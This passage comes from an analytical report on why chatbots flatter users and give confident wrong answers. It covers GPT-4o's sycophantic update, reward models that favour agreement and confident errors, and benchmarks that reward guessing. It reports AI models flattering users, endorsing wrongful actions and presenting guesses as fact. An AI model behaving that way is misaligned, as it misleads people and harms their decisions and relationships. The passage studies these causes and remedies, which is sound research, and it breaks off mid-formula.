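Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature, and σ turns the total into the probability that they prefer A. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

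Claude 2's reward model also favoured flattery. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above flattery, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored flattery higher 45 percent of the time.

This doesn't establish that human approval is the main cause, and the same study gives reasons to doubt it. Some kinds of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds fell when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

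Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed up that last point with three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They measured sycophancy before and after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, and again after preference training. By the end of fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, larger commercial models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. The small models could therefore have learned flattery indirectly from human approval.

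Researchers at Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) found that people's preference for agreeable answers was weak on average but strong in some cases. A grader scored how far each answer in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user. In the set that Anthropic had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and 1.5 points in the third set. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the gap widened to 23.4 points. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three sources to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since its voters are ordinary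 users rather than paid raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a cause that involves no human ratings. Without mentioning flattery, they asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained one small model on scores from a grader following these instructions, and another with instructions favouring the opposite value. Across 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, the first kind of training led to wrongful agreement 2.95 points more often than the second.

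So users' approval is one of several sources of flattery. This does little to reduce developers' responsibility, since they also choose the example answers and the grading instructions. In GPT-4o's case, the thumbs signal probably strengthened the model's existing tendency to flatter.

### What flattery does to people, and how they rate it

Many people now ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and family, where flattery can do more damage than praise for a silly café. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the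 time.

In one of the experiments in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering one rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. The last two figures probably overstate the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy.

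In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. Over three weeks, people who talked to the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

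In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they leaned before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chatbot, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced this benefit, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

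That last result suggests a limit to how much flattery people want, and Conlon and Schwardmann think current models may already be near it. It also helps explain the reception of HH. A user in an A/B test may like a handful of warm answers but find the same warmth absurd by the fiftieth. OpenAI similarly admitted in its first explanation that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

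### The rule and the reward

OpenAI published a much longer Model Spec in February 2025. The company wanted its chatbot to flatter people less, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. The April 11 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which applied from two weeks before the update, sets out the goals of releasing models that empower developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage. None of these goals is about how often people return to ChatGPT.

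OpenAI had a rule against flattery and a reward that encouraged it, so one can ask which of the two was the objective it chose. The case for the rule is that OpenAI wrote it down as its aim. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec "a target for where we want model behavior to go" and says the company trains towards it and evaluates against it. On this view, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only a proxy for useful answers, and a reasonable one, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

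But a rule can influence a model only through the data and rewards that developers build from it. OpenAI trained the model to optimise a weighted mix of considerations that the company had chosen. Fitting the Model Spec was one of them, and the update gave users' approval more influence. At release, OpenAI had measurements of users' approval but had not added a test for whether the model followed the rule against flattery.

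OpenAI deliberately pursued users' approval, but that does not mean it chose flattery. Its plan would have worked equally well if users had liked HH just as much for its better answers. Training led the model to flatter users because flattery won approval, and the company failed to rule this out.

### How far developers can reduce flattery

A few sentences in a system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI relied on this on the Sunday night, and Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured a similar effect in GPT-5.4-mini. They tested the model on questions while a user kept pressing it towards a wrong answer. It was right 59.6 percent of the time without special instructions, 81.9 percent when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7 percent when told to put agreement first.

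Across two experiments with about 400 people in total, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although its instructions were to stay respectful. A company that chose the version users rated highest would have rejected it.

Training can reduce flattery more than a prompt can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 commercial and open models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that called for some pushback. The share of answers that wrongly went along with the claim ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models close to zero. Flattery at the high end of that range is therefore avoidable, although the study used test messages rather than real conversations and doesn't show what each developer did differently.

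Memory can bring some of the flattery back. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the message, wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI also mentioned cases where memory made the flattery worse.

OpenAI also reduced flattery in GPT-5, released in August 2025. The model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to Futurism's *What Obsession?*, they were upset enough that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

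### Mistake, foreseeable result or commercial choice

An honest mistake in combining rewards is a good explanation of what happened in training. Each change had looked harmless on its own, and OpenAI didn't realise how far the new mix had weakened an existing signal that restrained flattery. It withdrew the update within days and published an unusually frank account of its errors. A company that wanted a flattering chatbot would be unlikely to do that, although ridicule on social media also gave OpenAI a reason to act quickly.

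The mistake explains less about why OpenAI released the update. It was already known that rewarding approval might produce flattery. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, and Sharma and colleagues had put their questions and code online in 2023. OpenAI admits that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research there, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The published evidence on preference training is mixed, so nobody could have predicted how strongly this particular combination would flatter users, and that uncertainty was a reason to run an available test.

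The main evidence for a commercial choice is that daily return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team by April 2025, and HH did well on them. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company watches whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But people return to slot machines as well as to good search engines, so a high return rate alone doesn't show that a product is useful. Pressure to raise the rate continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

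Engagement helps to explain why OpenAI trusted the A/B test over its own testers, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted more flattery in order to get more visits. The wider market does not seem to be moving towards flattery either. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

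The evidence best supports the second reading for the release of HH, that the flattery was a foreseeable result OpenAI failed to test for. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, this was negligent if the people who approved the release thought the testers' unease was a minor complaint about tone, and closer to reckless if they had read what the Model Behavior team was writing on Slack.

By the time OpenAI decided to keep GG, it knew about the flattery. Altman had said publicly that more than one update was too sycophantic, and the company still made one of them the default again for hundreds of millions of people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did so because GG was better at maths, science and coding, so the decision was neither an accident nor a plan to hook users. OpenAI accepted some flattery to get a more capable model, and it took more than three months to release a default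 model that flattered less.

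## Confident wrong answers: why training and grading produce them

A flattering answer pleases the user, but chatbots also give wrong answers to factual questions where the user has no preferred answer, and they sound as sure of these as of correct ones. A model that does this is overconfident, meaning it is right less often than its tone suggests. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. When a model has no basis for an answer, it could also abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

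Models often guess when they don't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai wrote the paper with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, and they published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). They argue that pretraining leads a model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They conclude that hallucination is an "unintended outcome" of training objectives and incentives. If so, chatbots that give confident wrong answers resemble Kerr's insurance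 clerks, who overpaid claims because of how their employer counted mistakes.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Models repeat false statements from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if all of that text were true. Their proof compares producing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. The second task is a yes-or-no classification problem, like telling photos of dogs from photos of cats, and statisticians know a good deal about why classifiers fail.

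Any language model can serve as a classifier, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above a certain threshold, the classifier answers "valid", and otherwise it answers "error". The researchers then imagine testing this classifier on a mixture. Half the examples are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random. They prove that

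err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a text it generates is wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the classifier gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid texts and |V| is how many there are.
- E is the set of plausible but wrong texts and |E| is how many there are. The classifier's threshold is 1/|E|.
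- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and the share of the source text that they really make up.

Suppose, for example, that people who write about a certain woman always give her date of birth, but the training data contains none of their pages. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 days the same probability. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is correct to reject the wrong dates, but it also rejects the right one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or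 about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test, in which each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the classifier accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice its weight. If the classifier instead rejects valid texts, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts about the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid texts among them can receive a total of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

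A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because of the term δ. Such a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, although writers in the example never say it, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. Under the theorem, a model can therefore be free of errors, but not if it is also calibrated in this sense and unable to tell valid answers from invalid ones.

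Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives 70 percent of its probability to a group of texts that make up only 60 percent of the source. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss that training is designed to minimise, so few such gaps should remain after training. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the gap, δ, is exactly the rate at which the loss would change under this rescaling. A pretrained model thus guesses dates because it imitates people who state dates. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, since the theorem already allows for them.

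### Facts that appear only once

The researchers also estimate how often a pretrained model will be wrong about arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Their estimate depends on the singleton rate, the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

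The number of facts a model has seen only once matters, even if the model memorised them, because it indicates how many facts the model has never seen. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear only once in the log, can expect about one in five of the next sightings to be of a new species. Similarly, a large number of obituaries that appear only once in the training data implies that many more never reached it.

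For a fact the model has never seen, the classifier does no better on average than a coin toss. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the proof relies on a simple trick. Training can't depend on an answer that wasn't in the data, so one may pretend that someone draws the true answer at random after training has finished. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

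err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance and is small only when N is large. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent for a million examples and 19 percent for a billion. The bound is close to the best possible, because the researchers describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

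Vempala and Kalai proved a simpler version in 2024, without questions or abstentions. According to *Innovation* (2026), which extends their work, their theorem is that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the probability of facts missing from its training data is greater than an error term. The theorem does not guarantee hallucination when few facts are missing.

This is why models make few errors about capital cities. Training data mentions nearly all of them many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Models also make few spelling errors, but this is because most misspellings break regular patterns, and a model that has learned the patterns can reject a misspelt word it has never seen.

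The rarity of facts in training data doesn't explain some hallucinations. Web pages and reading lists mention most published books and articles several times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database. They give a similar explanation for letter counting. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", probably because it processes words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than in letters. A later DeepSeek model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Both failures are consistent with the first theorem, because a poor classifier is also a poor generator, but nobody could have predicted from the theorem that references would be a problem.

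### When guessing pays

After pretraining, developers use post-training partly to remove such errors. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. He and his co-authors think post-training falls short because developers choose between methods and models by their test scores, and most tests use right-or-wrong grading. This gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

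If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who is 30 percent sure of an answer gains 0.3 points on average by writing it down. A random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays would get about three right and 997 wrong. Under the same scoring, it would still do better than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

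The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's chance of being right is c, guessing earns on average

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score only if c is greater than (1 − c) × L. Adding c × L to both sides gives c × (1 + L) > L, so the break-even confidence is L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Break-even confidence | Average gain from guessing when 30% sure | Average gain from guessing when 80% sure |
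|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question comes with its scoring rule, such as one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one. When unsure, a good model would guess if wrong answers carried no penalty and decline to answer if the penalty were high. The researchers want to add such rules to the popular tests because they think another specialised hallucination test would make little difference while the popular ones still rewarded guessing.

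### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, the researchers examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. They included GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

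The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' messages out of ten. Even there, an honest "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Several of the tests also use language models as markers, which sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct.

Ten tests are a small sample, and abstention doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In SWE-bench, running the software's tests usually reveals a failed repair, whereas a reader may never discover that a birthday is false. Some tests outside the ten do reward declining to guess. In a well-known test of social bias, the model is asked who probably planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, the tests in the survey are among those that developers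 cite when they announce a new model.

Results from two small OpenAI models show how much right-or-wrong grading can hide. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
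| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models see only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It had cautiously declined questions before, and because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for declining, its score understated how many it could answer.

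These error rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company hired people to write the questions and required that most of the questions make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Comparing the models' scores is more informative than looking at any one score.

### An experiment with four models

In February 2026 the researchers tested whether right-or-wrong grading would discourage a developer from using a method that reduces hallucination. They gave every SimpleQA question to each of four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

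The method was a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first one. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know". A model that invents a date will often invent a different one the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

In the first condition, the models saw the questions without any scoring rule. The table shows their average scores per question, first with no penalty for errors (the same as accuracy) and then with one point off for each error.

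| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy because it sometimes discarded a correct answer, but it raised every model's score under scoring that deducted a point for each error. GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from about 44 percent to 14 percent. A team that looked only at accuracy would have seen a seven-point loss and might well have dropped the method.

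The same arithmetic also shows a difference between the developers. Without the check, Claude declined about a third of the questions, while the other three models each declined fewer than one in ten. Claude therefore came last on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 it moved ahead of GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers warn that they did not set out to rank the models and used default settings throughout. Even so, the models guessed at different rates although their developers all faced the same leaderboards.

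In the second condition, each question came with its scoring rule. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. The gain was 1 or 2 points with no penalty and between 3 and 12 points with a penalty of 1. The no-penalty result is less impressive because the researchers changed the procedure for that case. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

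Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The models answered questions on which they were less sure than the rule required, or were surer than they should have been.

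The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful method look bad, but the paper contains no evidence that any developer rejected such a method for that reason.

### Objections to the theory

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies a related gap. A model may give a false answer because it can't retrieve the fact, or because training has rewarded it for not abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't measure them separately. Better storage or a web search helps with the first, and a change in rewards helps with the second. A few words about guessing in the prompt moved GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63 percent to under 2, which suggests that rewards or instructions matter a good deal. But one model's response to a prompt can't establish how the leaderboards affected models in training. Other parts of post-training may contribute too, since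 *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human ratings as a separate source of hallucination.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a language model doesn't choose between guessing and holding back, because all it does is generate text, so incentives can change the style of its output but can't remove the need to make things up. "I don't know" is also generated text, and a model may produce it without any insight into its own ignorance. But for a user, this matters less than whether the phrase appears when it should. With the consistency check, it did so often enough to raise all four models' scores whenever errors were penalized, which is hard to explain if incentives affect only style.

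Other critics accept that grading makes matters worse but argue that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs. One lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. This makes every model wrong on at least one question. Another proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that answers such questions with yes or no must therefore be wrong infinitely often.

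Kalai and colleagues reply that only pretrained models that stay calibrated have to hallucinate. As a counterexample, they describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator or from a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Both sides can be right because they count abstention differently. In the halting proof the model may only say yes or no, and in the other proof any output except the true one counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system allowed to abstain can trivially avoid hallucination by never answering, so the difficulty is to avoid it while still answering a wide range of questions. The claim that hallucination is not inevitable is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could know as much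 as today's and never make anything up. Still, a developer can't cite these proofs to explain why its model invents a birthday instead of answering "I don't know".

### How far the outcome was unintended

Hallucination can fairly be called "unintended" in the strictest sense. A developer gains nothing from a false birthday that it wouldn't gain from a true one, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a wrong answer below no answer. So hallucination was nobody's purpose, as the *Model Penal Code* defines the term. But Kalai and colleagues also write that accuracy-based tests "inadvertently" reward guessing, which suggests that nobody had noticed the effect, a claim that is much harder to accept.

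Examiners have understood for decades that penalising wrong answers discourages guessing. The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have also done so. In computing, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer as early as 1970. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), acknowledges that the idea of penalising confident errors "is not new".

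OpenAI also had evidence about its own models. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The system card released with o4-mini in 2025 gave an error rate of more than three-quarters on SimpleQA. The 2025 paper added proofs and a persuasive argument about leaderboards, but anyone at OpenAI who had read these reports already knew that the company's models gave confident wrong answers.

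Responsibility for the benchmarks themselves is more widely spread, because outsiders wrote many of them. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. A developer that trained its model to abstain while its rivals' models kept guessing could look worse on tests it had no power to change. This collective action problem supports the paper's case for reform across the field.

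But developers choose which results to advertise. Google and OpenAI have both published scores on several of the right-or-wrong tests in the survey. OpenAI designed SimpleQA to mark wrong answers separately from missing ones, yet companies often quote only the accuracy figure. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 as an example. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, reported a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

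A test can reasonably encourage guessing when its purpose is to measure a model's factual knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research organisation runs Google's revised version of the questions. The prompt includes the line "This is a guessing game, not a test" and states that wrong answers carry no penalty. By design, this method can't show whether the model would present a guess as fact when a user needed the truth.

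More importantly, each company decides how much leaderboard scores affect the way it trains its models and which version it releases. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It could have deducted points for wrong answers during its own training, however the public tests were scored. It also released GPT-5-mini although the older o4-mini had a slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA, so a large developer could evidently resist the pressure to guess.

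Kalai, Nachum and Zhang did the work at OpenAI, and Vempala is at Georgia Tech, as the *Nature* paper discloses. The OpenAI connection gives little reason to doubt the theorems, which any mathematician can check, or the experiment, whose code is public. The paper also uses an embarrassing result from OpenAI's o4-mini, although the comparison favours a newer OpenAI product.

The affiliation matters more for how they describe the cause. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* observes that the paper shifts responsibility to incentives that the whole field created. Blaming everyone's benchmarks is convenient for a company that chooses its own training rewards. That explanation also leaves out a commercial problem, put bluntly in the headline of a critical article, Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Users may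 not want a chatbot that keeps admitting ignorance. If companies know this and let their models guess for that reason, the guessing is a product choice, and reforming the benchmarks won't end it. The paper doesn't test that possibility.

By 2025, a developer that released a model like o4-mini knew that it would often state falsehoods with confidence. Whether the release was justified depends partly on what users gained from the model's guesses. When GPT-5-mini guessed instead of being as cautious as usual, it gave about six more right answers per hundred SimpleQA questions and 56 more wrong ones. Someone who can check each answer, such as a programmer looking for a lead, might accept that, but someone who asks about a drug dose and can't check the answer would be better off with "I don't know".

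## Confident wrong answers: how far developers can reduce them

A model can hold back at the right moments only if its confidence is somewhat related to its accuracy. Experiments on small open models and differences between released products mostly suggest that developers can raise or lower overconfidence. If so, overconfidence is more like a setting than a fixed defect of language models, and a company that leaves it high needs a reason. If no known training method could connect confidence to accuracy, developers could do little more than warn their users.

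### How post-training adds confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after post-training. It measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model answers 60 questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent right, the gap for those questions is 20 points. If it answers another 40 with 50 percent confidence and gets half right, the gap for those is zero. The average, weighted by the number of questions, is 12 points.

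On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The larger model in each family did better. But among the three larger models, calibration error after post-training ranged from 8 points for Meta's Llama to 22 for Google's Gemma, which suggests that the developer's methods matter as well as size.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking "how sure are you?" therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

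In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) writes of chatbots that confidently make things up: "This is not a bug. The system is working as trained." DeVilling blames human raters, who mark down answers that admit uncertainty. The essay is philosophical and contains no experiments, but others have tested the part of its argument about the reward model.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five open reward models, including the one at the top of a leading leaderboard. They took questions with known answers, from school maths to general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A sensible reward model would score plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and finally plain wrong answers.

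All five reward models tended to score unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging a right answer also made it much more likely to score below a wrong one. The table shows how much this hedging reduced each model's accuracy at picking the right answer, in percentage points, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Loss before correction | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
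| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The average loss before correction was 22.6 points. In the worst cases, the penalty for hedging outweighed any preference for correct answers. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. Training a chatbot on those scores would therefore favour confident wrong answers over hedged right ones.

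A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before computing its score. To make the correction, Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every list so that it no longer affected the score. The reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. After the correction, the models still tended to score plain answers higher on questions they got right, but now mostly scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong.

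The researchers did not train chatbots with the corrected reward models, and the big companies keep their own reward models private, so nobody outside can tell how far the same bias affects ChatGPT or Gemini. The correction also failed for flattery, because agreeing with the user is often the right thing to do. But a developer that looks for the hedging bias can evidently remove most of it with little effort. Fein and colleagues call many such biases "complex downstream consequences of decisions made by developers" and add that some can't be seen without careful measurement. That description fits negligence better than intent, at least until someone has measured the biases.

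### What happens when only correctness pays

Raters can't be the whole explanation, because models also become more confident when a program marks their answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

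The reward depends only on how often the model is right, so training keeps shifting probability towards solutions that have scored before. The model becomes nearly certain of its answers to the training problems, and rightly so. But this certainty carries over to new problems that look similar, where the favoured solution may be wrong. The reward does nothing to lower the model's confidence, since a wrong answer scores zero however sure the model was.

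The evidence that this training makes calibration worse is more mixed than the papers' summaries suggest. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) state in the abstract of *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's confidence less reliable. Their results, however, show its calibration error falling slightly, from 0.163 to 0.135, because the model became more accurate, which narrowed the gap between its accuracy and its excessive confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), calibration error fell by about 3 points on maths, which the model had been trained on, and rose by nearly 5 on other subjects. Rewarding correctness alone reliably leaves models very confident. How much harm that does depends on whether accuracy keeps pace with confidence, and it often doesn't on subjects outside the training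 material.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, a developer can add it. The model states a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward becomes

R = z − (c − z)²

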